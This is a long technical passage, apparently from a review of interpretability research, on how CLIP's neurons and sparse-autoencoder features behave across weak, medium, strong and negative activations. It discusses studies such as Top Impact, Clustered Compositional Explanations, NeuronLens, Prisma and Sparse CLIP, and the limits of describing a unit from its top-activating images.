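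Some neurons that respond mainly to non-geographic concepts also respond more weakly to places. On a world map, an entrepreneurship neuron responds to California and a cold neuron responds to the Arctic. An immigration neuron responds to Latin America. Goh and colleagues caution that a weak response to part of one map could be an accident, and recommend checking whether the neuron also responds to the same region on other maps and to the names of places there.

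### What negative activations do

All three neurons had negative activations that people could interpret, but what these activations do in the model is less clear. As *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* explains, a ReLU follows the last block, so negative activations become zero before they reach the attention layer. If nothing else activates the Trump neuron, its output after the ReLU is zero for both a rainbow flag at −5 and an irrelevant picture at −0.1.

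A negative contribution can still matter by cancelling a positive one. If the contributions added up, a flag contributing −5 would reduce an activation of 35 to 30, still very strong, but would reduce an activation of 4 to zero. The inhibition would therefore matter mostly for images with a weak connection to Trump.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, tested this kind of inhibition in three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. By their definition, a neuron encodes the *absence* of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation:

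$$z(\text{image with the concept})<z(\text{image without it})$$

Such a neuron can arise from a negative connection to a detector for the unwanted concept and a positive connection to something else. To measure the effect, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 top-activating images for each unit in the last layer before classification. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and recorded the average activation.

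| Model | No patch | Random patch | Patch that activates the unit least |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, pasting in the least activating patches removed most of the activation, while random patches had little effect. The evidence from the vision transformer is weaker, because a random patch caused 40% of the drop. None of these models is CLIP, but the same experiment could test whether a rainbow flag inhibits CLIP's Trump neuron, by pasting a flag into a picture of Pence and measuring whether the neuron's activation falls.

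The patches that inhibited a unit in ResNet-50 often came from classes closely related to the one it helped to recognise. For example, features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, inhibited a unit important for recognising Border collies. Goh and colleagues describe CLIP's neurons as most inhibited by things that are, in an abstract sense, their opposites. The two descriptions may be more similar than they sound, since King and Trump are both American public figures whom captions need to tell apart. The East Africa neuron fits this explanation less well. The British flag and people of non-African descent are plausible alternatives that captions would need to distinguish, but many of the neuron's strongest negative activations came from military vehicles and handguns. Goh and colleagues speculate that Ghana's comparatively good rating for peacefulness may explain this, but did not test the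 idea.

Another experiment by Hesse and colleagues shows why an auditor should care about the negative side. They trained a model on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch and no malignant lesion did. A standard correction stopped the model from using the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but the model still used its absence as a sign of cancer. When the researchers put patches on the malignant lesions instead, the model recognised only 17% of them. Correcting for the absence as well raised this to 43%.

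### How representative are three neurons?

Goh and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable parts, and the researchers could not yet make sense of the remaining 6%. Those 6% were only three neurons, so the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 16%, or about 50 to 400 of the 2,560 neurons in RN50-x4's last layer.

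The concepts that activated a polysemantic neuron in CLIP were often superficially linked. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which look similar in writing. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined", though they do not rule out that the links could be coincidental.

The survey is weak evidence about intervals because its methods focus on each neuron's strongest responses. For their preliminary analysis of the layer, the researchers looked at top-activating images, synthetic images optimised to activate each neuron, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures. A neuron like the East Africa one could easily count as interpretable on this basis without anyone noticing what happens at medium activations.

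The researchers labelled and plotted intervals for only three neurons, about 0.1% of the layer. They chose these by hand from families of neurons whose subject they could already recognise. In one of the three, the content changed distinctly between medium and strong activations. Even if the neurons had been chosen at random, one in three would be compatible with a true rate between 1% and 91%. The case studies show that such changes occur in CLIP, but not how common they are.

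The results also depend heavily on one person's judgement, since Cammarata made all three plots. Hiding the activations from the labeller makes it hard to force the images into the expected order, so the broad patterns are probably real. The boundaries between categories are less certain, because a labeller who had been thinking about clothing or written text might have drawn them differently and described the same intervals in other terms.

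### Later work on CLIP

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this interval work on a CLIP vision transformer. OpenAI released RN50-x4's weights, so other researchers could at least check the original neurons, though with different probing images.

The closest recent study of neurons in a CLIP vision transformer is *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* by Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025). They recorded 24,576 units of ViT-L/14 on 500 synthetic images of coloured shapes and examined the 30 images that activated each unit most. One unit responded to both circles and squares, which they take as evidence of superposition. However, they recorded the outputs of each MLP, not the values inside it. These outputs go straight into the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status, so one would expect a mixture of concepts there. They also left out the other 94% of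 images for each unit, including all the weak and negative activations.

*From Colors to Classes* (2025) covers more natural concepts. It uses CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in several vision transformers from their top-activating images, and keeps only labels that pass a similarity threshold. In CLIP, an average of 309 neurons per layer had a label that passed. Such a label may still describe only the top of the neuron's activation range.

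Features for people and places also appear in vision transformers, at least among features learned under a sparsity constraint. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports features for Ireland and Germany, and Qin and colleagues found features for David Beckham and Lionel Messi in a ViT-L/14 that they had trained to be sparse. The Beckham feature first responded to beards, then to Ryan Gosling, and finally to Beckham. Both works illustrate their features with the examples that activate them most, so neither can show whether a nationality feature responds to flags at high activations and faces at medium ones. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) counts the units associated with each of seven racial categories in another ViT-L/14, but does not break the counts down by activation.

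Work on the ResNet models has also concentrated on strong responses. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, classified colour neurons from the image crops that activated them most. They found neurons in fairly early layers that responded to both a colour and its written name. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* found a butterfly neuron in a larger ResNet. The neuron's contribution through one attention head was largest for butterflies on clothing. Reducing each neuron's contribution to a single direction in the embedding space lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, but doing the same for each pair of neuron and head did not lower it. A neuron's contribution to the embedding therefore depends on both how active it is and which head it passes through.

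The closest parallel to the East Africa neuron comes from language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) recorded neurons of a Llama model on news articles about different topics. For most polysemantic neurons, the activations for each topic formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution with its own average, and overlap between topics was limited. Overlap was smallest in the neurons most relevant to a topic and largest in the least relevant ones, so a study that selects important neurons, as Goh and colleagues did, may find intervals that overlap less than those of a typical neuron.

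## Do the most strongly activating images show what a unit does?

Most researchers who want to know what a unit does look only at the images that activate it most. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used this method in their study of coloured shapes. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) label each feature of a sparse autoencoder for CLIP using the average embedding of its top-activating images. *NeuronEye* (2026) shows the patches that activate each sparse unit most and masks the rest of each image.

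Methods for describing a unit usually use few of its most strongly activating images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) point out in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the automatic method MILAN describes a neuron from 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, that is the top 0.03% and 0.2%, respectively.

### The case for looking at the top

The best argument for looking only at the most strongly activating images is that strong responses are the most selective. Under superposition, a weak activation may be interference from some other concept, but a very strong one would require interference from many concepts at once. The strongest activations of CLIP's Trump neuron, for example, came overwhelmingly from images related to Trump. The practice also keeps the number of images manageable. Looking at 15 images for every MLP neuron in ViT-B/32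 already means looking at about 550,000 images, and 100 images from each of five intervals would mean 18 million.

A check in *CLIP-Dissect* supports the argument. The names it gave to neurons fitted random images from the top 0.1% of each neuron's range quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% showed concepts only slightly related to the name. Colour names continued to fit better than object names. The neurons came from two ResNets trained on ImageNet and on the scene collection Places365, not from CLIP.

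Part of this decline occurs because each class is a small share of the dataset. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each makes up about 0.1% of the validation images. Even if a neuron detected one class perfectly, images of that class could fill only about a tenth of the top 1% and a fiftieth of the top 5%.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people can use top-activating images to predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least, then chose which of two further images activated it more. When those two images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time in all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing.

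The researchers then made the task harder for two of the models, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50. They kept the example images but took the two test images from less extreme parts of the range, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower ones. The units that people understood best at the extremes were not reliably the ones they understood best elsewhere.

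Some drop was inevitable, because the two images had more similar activations and small misjudgements mattered more. But seeing the top examples already helped much less at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. The activations also tapered off smoothly, without separate peaks that might have explained a sudden change.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images?

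If weaker activations hardly affected the model's output, it would not matter much that people can't predict them. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set each channel to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every validation image. They define the impact of neuron $k$ on an image $x$ as

$$I_k(x)=\frac{\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k(x)-\Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

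Here $\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k$ is the accuracy with the neuron minus the accuracy without it, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy, and $\Delta L_k$ is the same for the loss. A positive impact means that the neuron helps. *Top Impact* is the share of a neuron's total effect that comes from the fraction $\beta$ of images with the highest activations:

$$TI_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta|D|}|I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x\in D}|I_k(x)|}$$

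$D$ is the dataset and $x_{(1)}$ is the image that activates the neuron most, followed by $x_{(2)}$ and so on. If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal $\beta$.

On average, the top 0.2% of images accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's effect and the top 10% for 31%. Subtracting the published totals from one another gives the share for each interval:

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of total effect | Effect per image (average = 1) | Effect per image in the last block |
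|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.3% | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.03% to 0.2% | 1.3% | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 8.7% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 2% to 10% | 21.2% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 10% to 50% | 46.0% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Bottom 50% | 22.5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The 100 images that CLIP-Dissect relies on account for only 1.5% of the average neuron's effect. But each counts for about 7.6 times as much as the average image, so someone with time for only 100 images would do much better with these than with a random sample. Oikarinen and Weng describe the effect as spread "quite evenly" over all inputs. That fits the first layer, where the top 10% of images account for 12% of the effect, but it overstates the evenness in the last block, where they account for 39%.

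The method probably makes the effect look more spread out than it is. If a channel has an activation of about 0.4 on almost every image, later layers will have adapted to that value. Setting it to zero then disturbs the output for every image, even though the channel carries almost no information about what the image shows. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this. The loss also changes little on images that the network classifies with near certainty, and a neuron's top-activating images may often be among these. The formula also adds up absolute values, so small random disturbances accumulate instead of cancelling out.

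### Snow at the top, dogs lower down

Images in a unit's lower activation range don't always seem to be weaker examples of the concept in its top images. Oikarinen and Weng divided the positive range of neuron 136, in the last block of the same ResNet-50, into eight equal intervals and plotted the share of images from each class. Snow and skiing dominated the high activations, while dog-like animals appeared at lower ones, so methods that use only the top images miss these animals. By contrast, neuron 140 responds to birds over most of its range, with different kinds of bird at different activations.

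To describe neurons like these, Oikarinen and Weng use a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single name. The predicted activation for an image is

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows concept $c_i$, and $w_i$ is a learned weight. For the ResNet-50, such sums predicted activations on new images about twice as well as the best single-name method did.

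The plot of neuron 136 relies on ImageNet's labels, though, which give each photograph one class, so a husky in the snow counts as a dog and not as snow. The neuron could therefore be responding to snow in the background of some photographs in the "dog" interval. In addition, about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so roughly 12% of the images in any interval would show dogs by chance. Looking for snow in the dog photographs from the middle intervals would show whether the neuron has two roles.

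La Rosa and colleagues looked for such changes more systematically, using the five k-means intervals described earlier. Their method, *Clustered Compositional Explanations*, finds a label for each interval by combining up to three concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT. It needs a dataset in which people have outlined the concepts in every image. For each interval, it searches for the formula whose outlined regions best match the positions where the neuron's activation is in that interval. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area:

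$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap S|}{|M\cup S|}$$

$M$ is the set of positions in the activation interval and $S$ is the set of positions that the label covers.

In ResNet-18, the labels often became more specific as activation rose, which La Rosa and colleagues call *progressive specialisation*. Low activations matched general things such as buildings or sky, and higher ones matched more complex objects. Sometimes this was visible within a single image, where activations were high on an object and lower on its surroundings. One neuron responded to streets in more and more specific contexts. Another had labels with no obvious connection, including a windmill, a closet and an amusement park.

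La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% polysemantic over the full activation range. An earlier study that used only the highest activations had found 31%. Checking five intervals could explain the difference, because each interval gives another chance to find unrelated concepts. If each independently had a 31% chance of showing them, $1-0.69^5\approx 84\%$ of neurons would show them in at least one interval. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones. Still, a researcher who sees only the top interval will call many more neurons monosemantic.

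### Are weak activations signal or noise?

The overlap scores at first suggest that the lowest activations are the easiest to explain:

| Interval | Average overlap score, ResNet-18 | Generic labels, ResNet-18 | Generic labels, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

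But the labels for the lowest interval were mostly like "black or blue or grey", which describes part of nearly every photograph. Large regions overlap by chance. If a label covers half of all positions and an interval covers a third, the expected score is 0.25 when the two are unrelated. If each covers 2%, the expected score is 0.01. A score of 0.09 for a rare object is therefore much better evidence than 0.27 for a mixture of common colours.

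La Rosa and colleagues confirmed this suspicion by running their method on untrained networks as a control. The activations of these networks depend on random weights, and the method gave the same generic labels in every interval. They call intervals with these labels *unspecialised*.

The layer recorded in DenseNet-161 has no ReLU, so its lowest interval contains negative values and its middle interval contains values near zero. Generic labels were concentrated in the middle interval, while the lowest and highest intervals usually had specific labels. This fits the negative side of CLIP's Trump neuron, and it suggests that the uninformative activations are those near zero rather than the lowest ones.

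An interval near zero can also look generic simply because it contains most of the dataset. Suppose that 30% of all images show a person and that 94% of all images fall in one interval. Then between 25.5% and 32% of the images in that interval must show a person, whatever the unit does. We can therefore learn little about the unit from the interval's generic appearance.

Activations without a recognisable concept still affect the output. La Rosa and colleagues found that masking the activations in the lowest interval changed 9.7% of predictions, while masking those in any other interval changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, so strong activations again had a large effect for their number. The 9.7% could mean that weak activations carry information jointly with other neurons, or just that masking them pushes the network into a state that never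 occurred in training. Masking the same number of activations at random would help to distinguish these explanations.

A sensible rule for CLIP would be to trust a concept in a weak interval only if it is clearly more common there than in the whole dataset, and if the same analysis of an untrained copy doesn't also find it.

### Intervening on one range

If different ranges of a neuron carry different concepts, it should be possible to remove one concept by changing only its range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* tests this with a method called NeuronLens. For each neuron and concept, NeuronLens computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations on inputs with that concept, and assigns the concept the range

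$$[\mu-\tau\sigma,\;\mu+\tau\sigma]$$

With $\tau=2.5$, the range covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution. NeuronLens sets the neuron's activation to zero when it is inside this range and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

These tests used only language models: BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. One task was to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories. The researchers selected half of the neurons in GPT-2's second-to-last layer and 30% of those in Llama's.

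| Model | What was set to zero | Accuracy lost on the target category | Accuracy lost on other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Whole neurons | 81 points | 15 points |
| GPT-2 | One range | 78 points | 1.5 points |
| Llama | Whole neurons | 99 points | 91 points |
| Llama | One range | 99 points | 66 points |

Changing only the range also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text than removing whole neurons did. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 7.9 with the range change and to 12.2 with the neurons removed. The researchers found a similar advantage with features from sparse autoencoders.

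The results for GPT-2 are impressive, but an intervention that changes fewer activations should do less damage anyway. A fairer comparison would use a different range containing the same number of activations. The ranges are also very wide. If two categories have normal distributions of equal width with means one standard deviation apart, the range for one covers 93% of the other's activations, falling to 7% when the means are four standard deviations apart. Llama lost 66 points on other categories, which suggests a lot of overlap.

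The formula would need changing for CLIP, whose neurons tend to have exponential tails. In an exponential distribution, the mean and standard deviation are equal, so the range would run from below zero to 3.5 times the mean. That range would include all the weakest activations and leave out the strongest 3%, which are probably the best examples of the concept.

### Superposition or a meaning that changes with activation?

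A neuron like 136 also raises a problem for research on superposition. A neuron may respond to several concepts because it has one meaning at high activations and another at medium ones. This would be a form of *mixed selectivity*, a neuroscience term for cells that respond to combinations of several things. Researchers could mistake it for superposition, train a sparse autoencoder, and find features whose top-activating images are consistent. They would then conclude that the autoencoder had undone the superposition, when it had only separated the two activation ranges. They couldn't detect this mistake by looking only at top-activating images.

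This is a fair criticism of such studies, but looking at intervals doesn't necessarily show what a unit does either, because superposition can produce the same pattern. If full-strength snow adds 0.9 to a neuron's activation and a dog adds 0.4, snow will fill the top interval and dogs will be common in the middle one. Faint snow can also produce 0.4, so that activation alone doesn't distinguish it from a dog, and the network has to use other neurons to tell them apart.

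Steering could distinguish between the two explanations. An experimenter could take a snowy image and lower the neuron's activation from 0.9 to 0.4, leaving everything else unchanged. If later layers use a medium activation as a sign of a dog, the output should become more dog-like. If the neuron is one part of two overlapping directions, the output should mainly become less snowy. Studies of CLIP have so far reported the images in each range without running this experiment, so a change like the one in the East Africa neuron fits either explanation.

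### Top images depend on the dataset

Even the images in the top interval can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT's final layer, number 221, whose most activating sentences in one dataset seemed to be about song titles. In a second dataset, of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences also shared a pattern, but it was unrelated to the meanings of song titles. A label based on either dataset alone would have been convincing but incomplete. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey that discusses the study, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

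The survey lists several possible causes of the illusion. The datasets occupy such different regions of BERT's activation space that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. Sentences close together in that space also tend to have similar meanings, so the sentences with the most extreme activations in a dataset may resemble one another because they are neighbours, rather than because the neuron detects what they share. Annotators' mistakes in labelling the patterns may also contribute.

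Something similar could well happen with CLIP. Its training images came from all over the web, while an auditor may use ImageNet, which has far fewer screenshots, posters and memes. A neuron that responds to a written slogan might then appear to detect red hats. Sampling more intervals from the same dataset would not solve this, because every interval would lack the same kinds of image. The BERT study recommends using several datasets, and an auditor of CLIP could easily compare the top images from datasets of photographs, artwork and web pages.

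Explanations based on the highest activations are also easy to manipulate, as two 2023 studies cited by Oikarinen and Weng showed. This matters if a developer has a reason to make a model look harmless.

### Tests on CLIP

Top Impact, neuron 136 and the five-interval labels all come from image classifiers, and NeuronLens comes from language models. The strongest evidence on CLIP itself favours the top of the range. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied how MLP neurons affect the embedding through later attention heads. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, they define this *second-order effect* on image $I$ as

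$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\;P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w_n$$

The neuron's activation on token $i$ is $p_i$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is the attention from the class token to that token in head $h$ of layer $l'$. The remaining factors are fixed weights that convert the neuron's output into a direction in the embedding space.

In ViT-B/32, the researchers replaced these effects with their averages for all neurons in a layer at once, except on the images where each neuron's effect was largest. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. When they instead averaged out only each neuron's 100 largest effects, accuracy fell significantly. They conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. In the ResNet-50 that Oikarinen and Weng studied, the top 2% of images accounted for only 10% of the effect.

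The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by the size of the effect, which always makes the top images look more important than ranking by activation does. A strong activation on a patch that later heads don't use would have a small effect, so the images that matter most need not be the top-activating ones. They also replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, and checked whether accuracy fell instead of adding up every small change. Their approach better excludes constant offsets, but ImageNet accuracy could easily stay the same while a weak association between faces and places disappeared.

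Concentrating on the largest effects did not show that neurons have a single meaning either. The descriptions that best matched one neuron's effects included stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

Newer work on CLIP has more often compared different units than different activation ranges of the same unit. Dreyer and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features with more influence on CLIP's output tend to be easier to interpret. This is a reason to start an audit with those features, but it doesn't show what their weaker activations mean.

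No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured Top Impact in CLIP, although the experiment would need little compute. Testing all 3,072 neurons in one layer of ViT-B/32 on 5,000 images would require about 15 million runs through the later layers, which would probably take hours on a single modern GPU. Replacing activations with their averages and ranking the images by activation would give a figure directly comparable with the shares for ResNet-50.

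## What changes when sparse autoencoder features replace neurons?

If neurons mix several concepts, researchers can instead plot activation intervals for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The sampling procedure stays the same, but there are many more units to sample, and in the usual kind of SAE, feature activations are never negative. Unlike a neuron, a feature may also not reflect what CLIP encodes, because it comes from a second network trained afterwards and is not part of CLIP itself.

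### Training an SAE on CLIP

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns a token's activation vector $x$ into feature activations, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions $d_j$. Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases so that $\hat x$ is close to $x$ and few features are active, while CLIP's weights stay fixed.

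The most widely used SAEs for CLIP come with *Prisma*. They cover all 12 layers of ViT-B/32 and have 49,152 features each. The two matrices in each SAE contain about 75 million weights, nearly as many as the 88 million in the whole image encoder. The researchers trained each SAE with one pass through ImageNet, which provides about 64 million token vectors, and made separate versions for all tokens, for patch tokens only and for the class token only. Since ImageNet has few posters, memes or screenshots, these SAEs had little chance to learn features for them.

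Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas had already described SAEs for CLIP in posts on the forum LessWrong in 2024. Fry noticed that replacing the activations in CLIP's final layer with an SAE's reconstruction could lower the model's loss. Daujotas used features from the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, to edit the generated pictures.

The Prisma team also found lower losses in some layers and suggested that an SAE may remove noise, but the effect is tiny. In the last layer, the loss fell from 6.762 to 6.758. Both values are close to 6.908, the loss from guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A model that classifies most images correctly should have a much lower loss, so the researchers probably left out CLIP's learned scale $\gamma$. Qin and colleagues found that using a Prisma SAE lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 68.8% to 67.5%.

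A researcher can now record 49,152 values for each of an image's 50 tokens. Most are zero and don't need to be stored. If each token has 500 active features, and each feature's number and activation together take four bytes, a million images take about 100 gigabytes per layer.

Some features never activate, and how many depends on which tokens the SAE covers. In the SAEs for all tokens, practically every feature is alive. In those for the class token alone, L1 training left only 2.5% to 4.5% of features alive in the first four layers but nearly all of them in the last two. The class token has little to encode in the early layers, and the features alive there are hardly selective. In the third layer, an average image activates 712 of the roughly 1,250 live features, so each fires on more than half of all images on average.

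The number of dead features also depends on the criterion. Qin and colleagues counted a feature as active if at least two images activated it above 0.001. By this test, only 45% of the features in a Prisma SAE for the last layer's class token were active on ImageNet, although *Prisma* lists at least 98% as alive in its SAEs for that token.

### Why are so many features active at once?

SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a language model, have 12 to 74 active features per token. *Prisma* reports more than 500 per patch for CLIP, and its SAEs for all tokens exceed 1,000 in 11 of the 12 layers. A combination of 768 independent directions can represent any vector of 768 numbers exactly, without training. An SAE that needs 1,500 directions for a token uses only 3% of its dictionary, but its description of the token is longer than the original vector.

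*Prisma* proposes four reasons for this density. First, images may contain more information per token than text. Second, a patch covers a larger part of the input than a word does, since ViT-B/32 has about 50 tokens per image and GPT-2 can read 1,024 at once. If each image token has 500 active features, an image has about 25,000 activations, which is within GPT-2's range of about 12,000 to 76,000 for a full-length text. Third, the class token may need more features than a patch because it summarises the whole image, so no single level of sparsity would suit both. Fourth, researchers borrowed the training methods from work on language, and methods designed for images might produce sparser features.

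Prisma's own evaluations suggest that the training method and settings matter a lot:

| SAE for the residual stream | Active features per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, layer 6, weak L1 penalty | 966 | 99% |
| Patches, layer 11, strong L1 penalty | 89 | 72% |
| Class token, layer 12, L1 penalty | 386 | 65% |
| Class token, layer 12, Top-K | 64 | 84% |

In the last layer, Top-K explained more of the class token's variance than the L1 penalty did, with a sixth as many features. The two SAEs for patches show that a stronger penalty can cut the number of active features tenfold, but with worse reconstruction. So the figure of 500 depends on how the SAE is trained, not only on CLIP. A sparser SAE isn't necessarily better for an auditor, though, because *Prisma* reports that the Top-K SAEs with 64 or 128 active features still had polysemantic ones.

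Density also affects how many images have an activation of zero. In an SAE with 1,000 active features per token, an average feature is active on 2% of tokens. If tokens were independent, it would be active on at least one token in 64% of images. The real share is lower because patches from the same image resemble one another, but taking the maximum over patches still leaves far fewer than 98% of images at zero.

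### A scale that starts at zero

Because the SAE's encoder ends in a ReLU, an interval plot for one of its features has no negative side. The civil rights images that inhibited CLIP's Trump neuron would all have an activation of zero on a Trump feature, as would unrelated images, so the SAE would need other features to represent civil rights.

This makes features easier to name, because each one represents only what is present. Opposition between two concepts becomes harder to see, but the decoder may still encode it. If the decoder directions of the Trump feature and a rainbow flag feature had a clearly negative cosine, adding one would partly cancel the other. An auditor can check this for any pair of features without running images through the model.

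Recording the dot product of $x-b$ with the direction $d_j$ alongside the feature's activation gives a continuous, two-sided scale like a neuron's, and shows whether images with zero activation are close to activating the feature or far from it. The encoder's value before ReLU, which can be negative, could be recorded instead, but this is a worse option. The SAE doesn't use the negative values in its reconstruction, so training is unlikely to put them in a meaningful order.

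### Matryoshka SAEs

Top-K fixes the number of active features in advance, even though a photograph of a street market probably needs more than one of a plain wall. A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains with many values of $k$ at once. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* introduces this design for CLIP's image and text embeddings. It uses powers of two for $k$, up to the size of the dictionary, and adds up the reconstruction errors:

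$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\lVert x-\hat x_i\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the reconstruction from only the $k_i$ most active features, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that level. The features at each level are a subset of those at the next. The smallest sets have to reconstruct the embedding by themselves, which favours broad concepts, and the larger sets can add details. After training, the user can choose any $k$ or keep every feature with a positive activation.

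This gives activation strength a clearer role than it has in an ordinary SAE. The feature with the highest activation on an image is used in every reconstruction, while one ranked 1,000th is used only when $k$ is at least 1,024, so training constrains its value much less. A feature's strong activations may therefore reflect the main content of an image and its weak ones fine corrections, but the published results don't include an interval-by-interval test of this.

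The researchers trained the SAEs on CC3M, a collection of captioned images, and evaluated them on ImageNet. These results are for dictionaries with eight features per dimension. "Same prediction" is how often an ImageNet classifier gave the same answer for the reconstruction as for the original embedding.

| SAE | Features at zero | Variance unexplained | Same prediction | Dead features in training |
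|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, $\lambda=0.003$ | 65% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 0 |
| Top-K, $k=64$ | 95% | 17.2% | 93.0% | 335 |
| Top-K, $k=256$ | 90% | 1.1% | 98.7% | 296 |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small $k$ | 83% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 4 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 75% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 22 |

The Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct embeddings very well and waste few features, but they are not especially sparse. With eight features per embedding dimension and 17% of them active, they have about 1.4 active features per dimension. The ordinary Top-K SAE with $k=256$ preserved just as many predictions as the sparser Matryoshka one and had fewer active features. Training a Matryoshka SAE also requires a dozen or so reconstructions of each embedding instead of one, although using the finished SAE takes no more computation than usual.

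### Building sparsity into CLIP

Qin and colleagues avoid the second network. Their Sparse CLIP applies ReLU to CLIP's final embedding and makes that embedding 72 times as wide, with 55,296 coordinates. It keeps the original contrastive loss.

This produces sparsity even though nothing in the loss penalises active coordinates. If no coordinate can be negative, the dot product of two embeddings is zero only if they have no active coordinate in common. The loss pushes mismatched images and texts apart, and with so many coordinates available, they can move apart by using different ones. Qin and colleagues cite a more formal argument, which shows that contrastive learning without negative values is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method for splitting data into parts that combine only by addition.

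In small experiments on 15 million pairs, ReLU without the wider embedding reduced accuracy. Adding an L1 penalty or Top-K instead made the embeddings sparse from the start of training and also reduced accuracy. With ReLU, sparsity developed gradually, and lowering the maximum allowed for the scale $\gamma$ left fewer coordinates active, though the researchers cannot fully explain why.

They then trained two sparse ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion pairs and compared them with a dense one. About 0.66% of coordinates (roughly 365) were active in the first model and 0.47% (roughly 260) in the sparser one.

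| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of six standard classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Finding the image for a caption (COCO) | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption for an image (COCO) | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Sparse CLIP classified images almost as well as an ordinary CLIP but was worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse models concentrate on the main subject of an image, whereas COCO captions often mention several. If so, an auditor looking for background cues might find fewer of them in Sparse CLIP than in an ordinary CLIP. The wider embedding adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which could account for some of the gains. A 72-fold expansion was the largest that fitted into 80 gigabytes of GPU memory.

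The researchers compared interpretability using Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same feature. Clarity counts every image with an activation above 0.001 equally, so it covers the whole activation range rather than only the highest activations. On ImageNet, the sparser model scored 0.559 and a Prisma SAE scored 0.519, against a dataset baseline of 0.485. The Prisma SAE's low score suggests that images across a typical feature's full range are only slightly more alike than ImageNet images in general.

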